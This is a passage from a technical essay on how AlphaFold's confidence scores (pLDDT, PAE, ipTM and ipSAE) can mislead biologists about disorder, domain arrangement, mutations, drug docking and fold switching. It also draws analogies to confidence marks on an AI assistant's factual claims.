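At most 4 percent of the high-scoring disordered regions had a close match in the Protein Data Bank, so AlphaFold 2 did not simply copy these shapes from known structures. Their sequences are also better conserved across species than those of low-scoring disordered regions, which can happen when a shape matters to the organism, even if the protein takes it only briefly. A high pLDDT in such a region suggests that the sequence can take the predicted shape, but the protein may spend most of its time without it.

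This makes a high score in a disordered region useful. Alderson and colleagues compared about 1,400 regions known to fold conditionally with about 500 disordered regions not known to do so. pLDDT separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.76, which means that in about one in four pairs with one region from each group, the region not known to fold has the higher score. The AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 depending on which database supplied the known cases. *How AlphaFold2 Predicts Conditionally Folding Regions Annotated in an Intrinsically Disordered Protein Database, IDEAL* (Anbo, Sakuma and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2's models with the known bound shapes of conditionally folding segments, and sorted the segments by whether the agreement was excellent, average or poor.

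### Neat but false structure in AlphaFold 3

Barbed wire at least looks wrong, because it runs in wide loops far from the rest of the protein, with rows of oxygen atoms sticking out like spikes. One of its bond angles is typically about four standard deviations from the normal value. Williams and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold 2 never really predicted these residues and just strung them together to fill the gap between the parts it could predict. If so, the bad geometry helps biologists see at a glance that there is no structure to interpret.

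AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, generates structures by diffusion. During training, the developers add random noise to the atoms' positions in known structures, and the network learns to remove it. To predict a new structure, the network starts from random positions and removes noise in steps. The result tends to have tidy local geometry even when the network has little information about the correct shape. The developers found that the model could generate plausible, compact structure where the protein is disordered, which they called hallucination.

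To reduce false structure in disordered regions, AlphaFold 3's developers added predictions from an AlphaFold 2 system to the training data. Those predictions show disordered regions as long, extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. This greatly reduced the false structure but did not eliminate it. What remains usually has a very low confidence score, so users can still find it, but they have to check the score because they can no longer recognize it by its shape.

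Williams and colleagues also think AlphaFold 3 may build folded structure, possibly false, where AlphaFold 2 produced barbed wire. But they see some signs that it gives higher and more accurate scores to regions that were near-predictive in AlphaFold 2. They could not study either change systematically because nobody had released AlphaFold 3 predictions for whole sets of proteins, as DeepMind had for AlphaFold 2.

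They avoid calling barbed wire a "hallucination" because they regard it as the absence of a prediction. They consider plausible structures the most dangerous hallucinations, including wrong folds with a high pLDDT. A language model's false statements are normally plausible too.

### A low mark on a date

If an assistant marked "1952" as doubtful in its sentence about Raymond Gosling and Photograph 51, the mark would need an explanation other than a wrong date, because 1952 is correct.

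The fact might be obscure. If few documents in the model's training data give the year, the model has little information to work from, much like AlphaFold 2 with a protein that has few known relatives. The reader should then look up the date.

The question might be ambiguous. Gosling took the photograph in 1952, but it first appeared in print in 1953. If the user had asked only for "the date of Photograph 51", both years would be defensible, and the model might divide its probability between them. Looking up the date would turn up both years, so the user would do better to ask a more precise question.

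Or the model might have been choosing between wordings, as it was with Franklin's birthplace and birth year. If it could also have written "in May 1952", the reader can ignore the mark, but a single color on "1952" would look the same in all three cases.

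## Well-predicted parts in an unreliable arrangement

AlphaFold 2 can predict each domain of a protein accurately and still put the domains in the wrong places relative to one another. The overall shape can be unreliable even when every residue has a pLDDT above 90.

pLDDT reflects only distances to neighbors within 15 Å, and a domain of 150 residues is about 40 Å across, so only residues close to the other domain have any neighbors there. Because the list of neighbors comes from the experimental structure, false contacts never enter the score if the real domains are far apart and the prediction shows them touching. Varadi and colleagues therefore recommend pLDDT for judging confidence within a single domain.

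The score does contain some information about the arrangement. Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of molecular structures, describes a prediction of the enzyme methionine synthase in which pLDDT dips near the boundary between two domains. It probably dips because some neighboring residues belong to a domain with an uncertain orientation, but a biologist could mistake the dip for disorder.

### An error for every pair of residues

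AlphaFold 2 reports a predicted aligned error (PAE) for every pair of residues, x and y. PAE is the expected error in the position of x, in ångströms, when the predicted and true structures are aligned on y.

Roland Dunbrack explains how AlphaFold calculates predicted aligned error (PAE) in a paper on its scores for protein complexes (Dunbrack, 2025, *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*). During training, the program aligns the predicted and true structures on three backbone atoms of residue y, which fix its position and orientation, and measures how far the predicted alpha carbon of residue x is from its true position. The network learns to assign a probability to each of 64 error ranges, each 0.5 Å wide, and PAE is the average error weighted by these probabilities. A PAE of 11 Å can therefore mean an error of about 11 Å, or an equal chance of 2 Å or 20 Å.

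Suppose a protein has 300 residues, with domain A at positions 1 to 150 and domain B at positions 151 to 300. All residues have a pLDDT above 90, and the PAE values are as follows.

| | Error in domain A | Error in domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Lined up on domain A | 2 Å | 25 Å |
| Lined up on domain B | 25 Å | 2 Å |

The AlphaFold database draws these values as a square plot, with the residues in order along both axes and darker green for lower error. This protein would give two dark squares along the diagonal, one for each domain, and two pale squares in the other corners. Readers can ignore the diagonal line, which is always dark because it compares each residue with itself. The pale squares mean that the predicted arrangement of the two domains is too unreliable to interpret. An expected error of 25 Å can reflect a modest mistake at the hinge, since a hinge angle that is off by 30 degrees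 moves a residue 50 Å from the hinge by about 26 Å.

If the domains' relative position were well predicted, the corner squares would be dark too. In *AlphaFold Error Estimates*, a guide for users of the ChimeraX molecular viewer, Goddard (2022) treats a placement as confident if its predicted error is under 5 Å.

### Arrangements that can mislead

A structure file needs coordinates for every atom, so AlphaFold has to put the second domain somewhere. EMBL-EBI's training page *PAE* gives the example of MDC1, a protein involved in the response to DNA damage. Its two domains appear close together in the predicted structure, which could suggest to a biologist that they work together, but according to the predicted aligned error (PAE), their relative positions are "essentially random".

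David, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *The AlphaFold Database of Protein Structures*, describe a mistake that a biologist could recognize without a confidence score. The growth hormone receptor spans the cell membrane, with one domain outside the cell and a long disordered tail inside it, but the prediction places the tail next to the outer domain. In another protein, PIK3R1, the predicted arrangement of domains would collide with the protein's partner in an experimental structure of the two together. David and colleagues note that this arrangement might still be correct for PIK3R1 alone, if the links between its domains are flexible.

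PAE is itself a prediction, and it can miss errors of arrangement. Goddard shows a predicted pair of DNA topoisomerase chains whose PAE plot correctly showed uncertainty about how the chains fit together. The plot also made each chain's shape look reliable, but those shapes differed from the X-ray structure too. Only a stricter setting for grouping residues by PAE revealed the uncertainty within each chain.

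A published study of how the protein MAGE-A4 attaches to a short helix of another protein, RAD18, also showed the helix in the wrong orientation. The researchers had failed to crystallize the pair, so they used an AlphaFold model and tested it by mutating residues at the predicted contact. The mutations stopped the proteins from attaching, as expected from the model. A later crystal structure by Forker and colleagues showed the helix pointing the opposite way.

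The mutations had not exposed the mistake because the same residues touch in both orientations. In *Response to Forker et al*, Griffith-Jones, Álvarez and colleagues (2024) argue that their study's conclusions still hold because they depended on which residues touch. They suspect that in small, water-repelling interfaces like this one, the orientation may make little difference to PAE. They also leave open the possibility that the helix attaches in both directions.

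### One score for how two chains fit

For a complex of several protein chains, AlphaFold condenses the PAE information into one number between 0 and 1, the interface predicted template modeling score, or ipTM. It first converts each expected error into a credit:

credit = 1 / (1 + (error / d₀)²)

An error of zero earns a credit of 1, and an error equal to d₀ earns 0.5. The value of d₀ depends on the number of residues, L:

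d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

For 500 residues, d₀ is about 8 Å. For two chains, A and B, the calculation then goes as follows:

1. Line up the structures on one residue of chain A.
2. Average the credits of all residues in chain B.
3. Repeat this for every other residue of chain A, and then for every residue of chain B, averaging over chain A.
4. Keep the highest average.

AlphaFold applies the credit formula to the whole range of possible errors rather than to PAE directly, but the results are similar. Researchers commonly treat an ipTM of at least 0.8 as a confident prediction and one below 0.6 as a probable failure, according to *High-Throughput Prediction of Protein–Protein Interactions Uncovers Hidden Molecular Networks*. *A simple probabilistic AlphaFold interaction score* notes that AlphaFold's interface scores generally can't be interpreted simply as probabilities, so an ipTM of 0.8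 doesn't mean the complex has an 80 percent chance of being right.

The average in step 2 covers the whole chain, including parts nowhere near the interface. Dunbrack demonstrated the effect with KRAS, a signaling protein, and the part of RAF1 that binds it. With only the folded parts, ipTM was 0.9. Adding an artificial disordered stretch to RAF1 left the score at 0.9, because AlphaFold could still align on a RAF1 residue and average over the fully folded KRAS chain.

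When both chains had 120 disordered residues, ipTM fell to 0.59. The best available average now covered a KRAS chain that was 59 percent folded, with credits of about 0.9, and 41 percent disordered, with credits of about 0.2:

0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.61

The predicted interface had not changed, but the score had dropped from the confident range to the range that indicates a failed prediction. Folded domains that aren't involved in the interaction lower ipTM in the same way. Many biologists had noticed that ipTM rose when they trimmed the proteins and reran the prediction, but they can only trim safely if they know which parts interact.

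### Dunbrack's correction

Dunbrack's replacement score, ipSAE, averages only over interchain residue pairs with a PAE below a cutoff, such as 10 or 15 Å. It also recalculates d₀ from the number of residues that pass the cutoff. Without this recalculation, a few pairs with low PAE could give a high score to proteins that do not interact.

Dunbrack's example is RAF1 with RIPK1, two proteins that are not known to attach to each other. With a cutoff of 15 Å and the old d₀ of 11.75 Å, the score was 0.46. Recalculating d₀ from only the 75 residues that passed the cutoff reduced it to 3.05 Å and the score to 0.04. An expected error of 10 Å receives a credit of 0.58 at the old d₀ and 0.09 at the new one.

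For KRAS and RAF1 with disorder in both chains, ipSAE was 0.8. Dunbrack also tested the score on 40 pairs of proteins known to form complexes and 70 false pairs made by mixing proteins from different complexes. With full-length proteins, the ipTM values of true and false pairs overlapped between 0.3 and 0.7. ipSAE separated the two groups better, with fewer pairs in this range. Cutoffs of 10 or 15 Å looked most suitable.

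The table shows six further predictions, with ipSAE at a cutoff of 10 Å.

| Proteins | Predicted arrangement | ipTM | ipSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDM2 and p53 | Correct | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| SIAH1 and calcyclin-binding protein | Correct | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| KEAP1 and NF2L2 | Correct | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| MAPK10 and SH3BP5 | Wrong part of SH3BP5 attached | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| RAF1 and lysozyme | Presumed not to interact | 0.39 | 0.01 |
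| RAF1 and RIPK1 | Not known to interact | 0.28 | 0.00 |

ipTM ranks the correct prediction for MDM2 and p53 below two of the bad ones, while ipSAE ranks all three correct predictions above all three bad ones. *FlyPredictome*, a 2026 atlas of predicted protein interactions in fruit flies, reports the same problem with MDM2 and p53, and with well-established pairs from flies and yeast. Their ipTM was low although the PAE plots showed clear interfaces.

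These tests are small, and randomly mixed proteins may be easier to reject than the plausible candidates a biologist would want to sort. Dunbrack adds that further tests are needed to see whether ipSAE can rank several models of the same complex by accuracy. Like ipTM, ipSAE keeps only the best-scoring alignment, so if two chains touch in two separate places, the weaker contact may not count.

### What an average hides

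Averaging pLDDT over a whole structure hides differences between its parts. If 200 residues score 95 and 100 residues score 35, the average is 75, in the "confident" band, although no residue scores near 75. A structure in which every residue scores 75 has the same average, but a biologist should use it differently.

Averaging the scores also can't add information about the arrangement that the individual scores lack. In the two-domain example, average pLDDT is above 90 whatever the angle of the hinge. A course by VIB, a Belgian life sciences institute, gives a similar example with five predictions of one structure. Most regions of even the worst prediction had very high pLDDT, but its pTM was only 0.39.

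pTM is the whole-structure counterpart of ipTM, and it averages the credits of all residues after the best alignment. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* gives a rough guide in which a pTM under 0.4 is bad and one above 0.8 is good. pTM does respond to the arrangement, but it cannot show where the problem is. With 300 residues, d₀ is about 6.4 Å, so in the two-domain example half the residues earn a credit of 0.91 and the other half 0.06. The resulting pTM is about 0.49. A protein with an expected error of 6.5 Å between every pair of residues would also get about 0.49, but its domains would be blurred throughout, while the two-domain protein has two accurate halves that a biologist could study separately.

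### Links between claims about Franklin

The assistant was asked why Rosalind Franklin did not share the 1962 prize. Its first three sentences, on her birth, Photograph 51 and the prizewinners, are true. Its fourth, that the committee considered her and passed her over, is false, but it seems to follow when the first three are read together as an answer. It would follow only if she had been alive and under consideration in 1962, and none of the three establishes that.

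Scores for separate claims do not determine how likely the claims are to all be true. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on confidence estimates for AI agents, gives the limits on that probability when nothing is known about how the claims depend on one another. It is at most the lowest single probability and at least the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of claims. For the three true sentences scored earlier at 95, 70 and 90 percent, it lies between 55 and 70 percent. Even if all three were certain, the claim about the committee could still be false.

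Language models make errors of this kind. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else. One model's biography of Dick Hanley combined a swimmer's birth date with the death date of a man from American football. FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and measures the share that a source supports, gave it 100 percent. Chiang and Lee's alternative groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checks the whole group against a single person's Wikipedia page. A biography of John Hemming that mixed three men scored 100 percent on FActScore and 71 percent on the alternative.

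The order of events can also make true statements misleading. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes so that each event was still true but the implied causes were false. FActScore distinguished the accurate summaries from the rearranged ones with an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The same language model, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.64 when it judged each summary as a whole. A method that checked single facts and also compared the order of events reached 0.65, which means it still ranked the rearranged summary above the accurate one in about one pair in three.

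A score on a link would have to measure how likely one claim is to be true if the claims it rests on are true, much as PAE measures the error at one residue when the structures are aligned on another. It would have to account for whether the claims concern the same person and whether the events happened in the implied order. Scoring pairs of claims would not always be enough, because a conclusion can depend on several claims at once, or on a fact that appears nowhere in the answer. In the answer about Franklin, the low score belongs on the step from the 1962 prize to the committee's supposed decision, and the fact to look up is the year she died.

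## High scores applied to mutations, drug binding and alternative shapes

Biologists also want to know things that AlphaFold's scores don't measure, such as whether a mutation will destabilize a protein, how a drug binds to it, or whether it has a second shape. A high score can mislead them in two ways. The score may be wrong, as when a residue with a pLDDT of 95 is in the wrong place, or it may be right but the biologist takes it as evidence about something else. Better training could reduce the number of wrong scores, but biologists could still make the second mistake even if every score were perfect.

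### Whether a mutation destabilizes a protein

A missense mutation replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Many do harm by making the protein less stable, so it unfolds more easily. Researchers measure the effect on stability as ΔΔG, the change in the energy difference between the folded and unfolded states.

There was some reason to expect pLDDT to reflect a mutation's effect on stability, since AlphaFold gives low scores to many stretches of protein that have no stable shape. In *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability*, Pak, Markhieva and colleagues (2023) tested the idea by comparing AlphaFold 2's scores for original and mutated sequences. They used 1,154 mutations in 73 proteins for which experimenters had measured ΔΔG, the change in stability.

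The change in pLDDT at the mutated residue had a correlation of −0.17 with ΔΔG, the change in stability. The score tended to drop when the protein became less stable, but this relationship accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation. For the average pLDDT of the whole protein, the correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Although 87 percent of destabilizing mutations lowered the score at the mutated residue, the size of the drop was unrelated to the loss of stability. In 796 mutants of green fluorescent protein, the change in pLDDT was just as weakly related to how brightly they glowed.

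AlphaFold's makers had warned against this use. In the database's FAQ, which Pak and colleagues quote, the makers wrote that AlphaFold "has not been validated for predicting the effect of mutations" and that users should not expect an unfolded structure when they enter a sequence with a destabilizing mutation.

A pLDDT score can be accurate without showing that a mutation destabilizes a protein. Suppose a protein's folded state is 3 kilocalories per mole lower in energy than its unfolded state. At room temperature, more than 99 percent of its molecules are folded. A mutation that eliminates this energy difference leaves only half of them folded, but the folded half may have almost the same shape as before. A pLDDT of 90 could then be accurate for both versions, because lDDT compares the prediction only with the folded structure.

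Mutations that disrupt the fold completely are a harder case. Buel and Walters (2022), in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, looked at three protein domains with such mutations, including one in BRCA1 that is associated with breast cancer. AlphaFold 2 still predicted folded structures that resembled the normal ones, so the predictions themselves were misleading.

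Stein and Mchaourab (2024), in *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models*, dispute the conclusion that AlphaFold 2 cannot predict the effects of mutations. They put each mutation into every sequence of the alignment that AlphaFold works from, instead of only the protein's own sequence. This made AlphaFold 2 switch completely to the shape found experimentally for a mutant of XylE, a transport protein. In the three domains that Buel and Walters had studied, however, the predicted structures changed very little. For the BRCA1 domain, similarity to the normal model fell from 0.986 to 0.974, where 1 means identical. But when Stein and Mchaourab calculated the energy of the predicted structures with a separate program, Rosetta, the results tracked measured stability well. For mutants of lysozyme, an enzyme from a virus, the rank correlation had a strength of 0.73. pLDDT was a weaker guide and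 could not predict the effect of individual mutations.

Other studies found that the predicted coordinates contain useful information about mutations. *AlphaFold2 Can Predict Single-Mutation Effects* (Mcbride, Polev and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of proteins that differ by one to three mutations. Across 3,901 structures, AlphaFold's predicted local distortions correlated with those in experimental structures. *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* (Akdel, Pires and colleagues, 2022) tested AlphaFold 2 models in three programs that predict the effects of mutations, and compared the output with measurements for 117,135 mutations. The programs did at least as well with these models as with experimental structures. But agreement was lower where pLDDT was below 50, so pLDDT was useful for deciding whether a structure was good enough to give to another program.

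A position's pLDDT in the normal protein may also give some indication of how much damage a mutation there could do. *Proteo-genomics-guided interpretation of somatic mutations in cancer genomes* (2026) reports a robust correlation, in several cancer genes, between pLDDT and stability changes calculated by the program FoldX, not measured in the laboratory. Each position also has only one pLDDT but 19 possible substitutions, so the score cannot distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

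### Docking drugs into predicted structures

Drug developers often use docking, in which a program tries many positions and orientations for a small molecule in a protein's binding pocket and picks the one that seems to fit best. *Knowledge Discovery and Drug-Repurposing Framework for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026) treats a pLDDT of at least 70 in the binding site as support for using a predicted structure in docking. But under the official interpretation, scores between 70 and 90 mean that some side chains are misplaced, and side chains line the pocket where the molecule has to fit.

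Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023), in *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?*, tested docking on 18 receptors from the largest family of drug targets. The 54 experimental structures of these receptors came out after AlphaFold 2's training data ended. The team docked drugs and similar molecules into AlphaFold 2 models, into older models based on related proteins, and into experimental structures that contained a different molecule. They counted a predicted pose as correct if it was within 2 Å of the experimental one.

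| Structure used for docking | Median error in the pocket | Correct poses |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 model | 1.3 Å | 15% |
| Older type of model | 3.3 Å | 9% |
| Experimental structure with another molecule | Slightly below 1.3 Å | 44% |

AlphaFold 2's pockets were far more accurate than those of the older models, but the difference in docking accuracy, 15 versus 9 percent, was not statistically significant. Two other docking methods gave similar results. In one example, AlphaFold 2's pocket for the drug aprepitant was closer to the true shape than the pocket in an experimental structure with another drug bound, but docking aprepitant into the AlphaFold 2 model gave a much worse pose.

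An average error doesn't show whether one misplaced side chain blocks the drug. In a pocket with 20 side chains, 19 might be off by 0.5 Å while one is off by 5 Å and sits where the drug should bind. The root-mean-square error, the type of average that Karelina and colleagues used, would be about 1.2 Å. The error would be the same if every side chain were off by 1.2 Å, but the pocket might still have room for the drug.

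Karelina and colleagues measured how accurate the predicted pocket actually was, rather than relying on AlphaFold's estimate. That accuracy was a poor guide to docking, so even a perfect confidence score for the pocket would have been too. The mistake is to infer from an accurate pocket that docking will work. AlphaFold 2 also predicts the protein without any drug, and Terwilliger and colleagues advise biologists to check by experiment any details that involve interactions missing from the prediction.

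Predicted structures can still help drug developers find new molecules. According to *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (2025), searches such as the one by Lyu and colleagues (2024) found ligands in similar numbers and of similar quality with AlphaFold 2 models and experimental structures. The models may show other low-energy shapes of the pocket, which suit different molecules. A search can also succeed by finding some molecules that bind, while Karelina and colleagues required the right pose for each molecule.

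Errors in the predicted structure don't always explain poor docking results. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, Wong, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) used docking to predict which bacterial proteins 218 antibacterial compounds attach to. The average AUC was 0.48 with AlphaFold 2 models and 0.46 with experimental structures, both no better than chance.

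### Binding sites altered to keep the drug out

Newer programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein and a drug together, without a separate docking step. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 percent of the molecules in a standard benchmark within 2 Å of the right position, but also notes concerns that the benchmark overlaps with the training data. These programs also give the drug's atoms a pLDDT, so a high score for those atoms now refers to the drug's position.

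In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these programs on binding sites they had deliberately damaged. One was the site where the enzyme CDK2 holds ATP, a molecule that supplies energy in cells. They changed the 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP and ran detailed simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay attached.

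| Change to the 11 residues | ATP attached in simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| All replaced with glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% |
| All replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% |
| Each replaced with an amino acid of very different size and polarity | 0% |

All four programs left ATP in place after the change to glycine, which the simulation partly supports. But when phenylalanine filled the pocket, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 still put ATP entirely inside it, and AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 still tended to place it in the same area. Some of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The programs also kept ATP in the site after the changes in size and polarity. In a second protein, MEK1, which was not in the training data, three of the four programs kept the drug in nearly the same pose through all three changes.

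The team then made the same kinds of changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78 percent of the molecules correctly when the site was intact. After the changes, it still put between 42 and 52 percent in the original pose, depending on the type of change. These rates depended little on the confidence score, so users could not have removed these poses by discarding low scores. Masters and colleagues simulated only a few systems, and some of the molecules might really stay attached, especially in the glycine versions.

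A high score for the molecule's position was wrong when the molecule could not attach. This probably happened because AlphaFold 3 and similar programs rely on related sequences and known structures. Changing a few residues hardly affects which of these a search finds, so the programs receive much the same information.

The programs also made mistakes when the team changed the small molecule instead of the protein, adding methyl groups one at a time to glucose so that it fit its enzyme less well. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its binding site after the first addition, although it was still attached 81 percent of the time in simulation. Boltz-1 kept it close to the site even after six additions, when the simulation showed no attachment. Masters and colleagues suggest checking for overlapping atoms and repeating predictions with small changes to the input.

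### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins have a region that can switch between two stable folds, for example from a bundle of helices to a sheet of strands. In *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching*, Chakravarty and Porter (2022) ran AlphaFold 2 on 98 of these proteins. For 93 of them, they could compare five predictions with experimental structures of both folds.

In a test on proteins that switch between two folds, 94 percent of AlphaFold 2's predictions were closer to the favored fold. That figure is partly a result of the method, which defined the favored fold as the one that most of a protein's five predictions resembled. The clearer result is that AlphaFold 2 found both folds for only eight of the 93 proteins, even after extra runs with different settings. It gave the regions that switch folds much higher confidence scores than it gave disordered regions.

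| Type of region | Average pLDDT | Residues scoring 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Single fold | 87 | 87% |
| Fold-switching | 80 | 74% |
| Disordered | 55 | 30% |

A pLDDT of 80 may be accurate for the predicted fold, but the same prediction could have a high lDDT against one experimental structure and a low lDDT against the other, and one number cannot describe both. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the predicted fold is the protein's only fold, or even its usual one. AlphaFold 2 missed the more stable fold in 30 percent of the 93 proteins. All five predictions for KaiB, part of the daily clock in cyanobacteria, showed its less stable fold.

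The score fails when biologists use it to choose among several predicted shapes. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues used AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and methods designed to predict alternative shapes to generate more than 280,000 predictions for 92 fold-switching proteins (*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, 2024). Together, the methods found both folds for 32 of the proteins, while AlphaFold 3 alone found both for seven. The methods succeeded with only one of seven other proteins that were outside the training data.

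One of the methods, AF-cluster, runs AlphaFold 2 on small groups of related sequences. It found the less commonly predicted fold for 18 proteins, but only seven of these folds were among its high-confidence predictions. About 30 percent of all its predictions matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70 percent of the highest-ranked ones. Keeping only the top-scoring predictions would have discarded correct folds and increased the share of folds that no experiment has shown.

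The researchers suspect that AlphaFold 2 memorized some of the folds. When they gave it the sequence of one domain of the bacterial protein RfaH, without any related sequences, it predicted a bundle of helices all 25 times. In experiments, that domain forms a sheet on its own. The helices match a structure of the whole protein that was probably in the training data.

Smaller changes of shape are easier to predict. Stein and Mchaourab used altered alignments to produce shapes of the enzyme adenylate kinase ranging from closed to open, and argue that AlphaFold 2 has learned something about the energy of folded proteins. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained without the alternative shapes they wanted it to predict. CFold correctly predicted 57 percent of them, mostly small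 or moderate changes, but systematically failed on fold-switching proteins.

The review *Fold-switching proteins* (2025) reports that newer designs (AlphaFold 3, other diffusion models and the protein language model ESMFold) also fail to capture both folds consistently. In *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box* (2026), Clore, Thole and colleagues found that AlphaFold's choice between two folds can sometimes be reduced to a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

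### Vinegar on a marble sink

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to clean white deposits off a marble sink. The assistant answers, with 99 percent confidence, that vinegar dissolves limescale. The claim is true and the score is justified, but vinegar would also damage the sink, because marble and limescale are both mostly calcium carbonate. The user wanted to know what to put on marble and could easily take the 99 percent as confidence that vinegar is suitable.

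A more accurate score for the claim about limescale would not prevent this. The assistant would have to score a separate claim, that vinegar is safe on marble. If it gave that claim 99 percent too, the score would be wrong.

A developer could look for such errors much as Masters and colleagues did with binding sites, by changing the detail that should reverse the answer. Vinegar is a reasonable suggestion for a stainless steel sink but not for a marble one. If the assistant recommends it with the same confidence for both, the score does not reflect the sink's material.

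## Colour bands, cut-offs and the use of scores as filters

Biologists usually see pLDDT as colours on a structure. Many then apply a cut-off, often 70, to decide which residues to keep. Protein designers use AlphaFold's scores to choose which proteins to make in the laboratory.

### Two color scales for one score

The AlphaFold database gives each of its four confidence bands a single colour. The ChimeraX viewer instead uses dark blue for a score of 100, light blue for 90, yellow for 70, orange for 50 and red for 0, and blends the two nearest colours for any score in between.

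| pLDDT | AlphaFold database | ChimeraX |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Yellow | Orange |
| 69 | Yellow | Yellow |
| 71 | Cyan | Yellow |
| 80 | Cyan | Greenish |
| 89 | Cyan | Light blue |

In the database's colours, residues scoring 69 and 71 look quite different, although their true lDDT differs by only about two points on average. Residues scoring 71 and 89 look identical. In ChimeraX, residues scoring 69 and 71 are almost the same yellow.

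*ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* (UCSF ChimeraX, 2026) discourages the database's colour scheme because it makes scores just above 70 look "deceptively more confident" than scores just below. According to a UCSF ChimeraX software ticket, the effect is worst when many residues in a structure score between 70 and 75, or between 65 and 70.

Many users learned the AlphaFold database's colours before they used ChimeraX. Obarska (2024) found ChimeraX misleading because yellow means a score below 70 in the database, but a residue scoring 80 can look yellowish in ChimeraX. Nakamura (2026), a professor of biochemistry, asked why the two displays differed in a post titled *displaying pLDDT in same color as Alphafold server?*. After reading an explanation, Nakamura still wondered whether AlphaFold 3 was "actually worse".

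Saudek (2025), in *AlphaFold3 structures coloured in ChimeraX*, raised the same problem. Goddard, who designed the ChimeraX colors, replied that everyone who had complained wanted their prediction to look more confident. Nobody had complained that the flat colors made scores in the high 60s look too poor. Goddard then noticed that the ChimeraX scale places each color at the top of the database's range for that color instead of the middle, which generally makes predictions look less confident. Goddard proposed moving the colors down the scale, but in June 2026 decided to keep them where they were, partly because people had used them for four years.

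Saudek also suggested stretching the colours between the lowest and highest scores in each structure. Elaine Meng, another member of the ChimeraX team, objected that the same score would then have different colours in different structures.

### A column meant for B-factors

AlphaFold's files store pLDDT in the column meant for B-factors, even though a high pLDDT means that an atom's position is more certain and a high B-factor means that it is less certain.

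Using AlphaFold's files as they are can spoil molecular replacement, in which crystallographers use a predicted structure as a first guess. The software gives less weight to atoms with high B-factors. Oeffner, Croll and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE*, warn that the most confident residues get the lowest weight unless the confidence scores are converted to B-factors. Crystallographers have repeatedly made this mistake.

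Oeffner and colleagues' tool, part of the crystallography package Phenix, prepares a prediction as follows:

1. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, since some versions of AlphaFold report 0.95 and others 95.
2. Remove residues that score below 0.7, unless the user sets another cut-off.
3. Convert each remaining score into an estimated error in ångströms: error = 1.5 × e^(4 × (0.7 − pLDDT)).
4. Convert the error into a B-factor: B = (8π² / 3) × error².

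A pLDDT of 0.95 converts to an error of about 0.55 Å and a B-factor of 8, and a pLDDT of 0.70 converts to 1.5 Å and a B-factor of 59. Without the conversion, the software would read the scores as B-factors of 95 and 70 and treat the residue with the higher pLDDT as less certain.

According to *AlphaFold two years on*, both major crystallography packages, Phenix and CCP4, now do this conversion when they import a prediction. But other prediction programs use the same column differently. RoseTTAFold stores an estimated error there and ESMFold stores pLDDT as a fraction, according to *Slice'N'Dice*, which describes a program for preparing predicted models. A value of 0.4 could therefore mean an accurate position or a very doubtful one, depending on which program wrote the file.

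### How 70 became a general cut-off

The database says the backbone is usually correct in residues scoring above 70. Oeffner and colleagues had two further reasons to remove residues below that score. Poorly predicted stretches often overlap with neighboring copies of the protein when the software tries to pack the model into a crystal. pLDDT also applies only to alpha carbons, and the other atoms in low-scoring residues are likely to be further off. Slice'N'Dice uses the same cut-off by default, as does the automated procedure in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*.

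Biologists use the cut-off of 70 for other purposes too. Fox's *Evaluating Structure Quality*, a chapter in a teaching guide, applies it to a model's average score. A structure could pass that rule even if a third of its residues scored 35. In protein design, *AlphaDesign* describes a pLDDT above 70 as one of the standard computational measures of success. The cut-off was chosen because the backbone is usually correct above it, so passing it doesn't show that a whole structure is reliable or that a designed protein will work.

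Even for single residues, the cut-off of 70 catches only a small share of the errors in some samples. In Terwilliger and colleagues' comparison with crystal structures, about 20 of every 1,000 residues scored below 70, and 15 of those were off by more than 2 Å. The 980 residues above the cut-off included another 115 errors of that size. Raising the cut-off to 90 would remove 44 of the 130 large errors, but also 96 residues that were within 2 Å.

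By Alderson and colleagues' figures, a cut-off of 70 removes more than a third of the residues in human proteins, and about a quarter of those removed probably have a definite structure. The cut-off also keeps some disordered stretches that fold only under certain conditions.

### Selecting predictions for training

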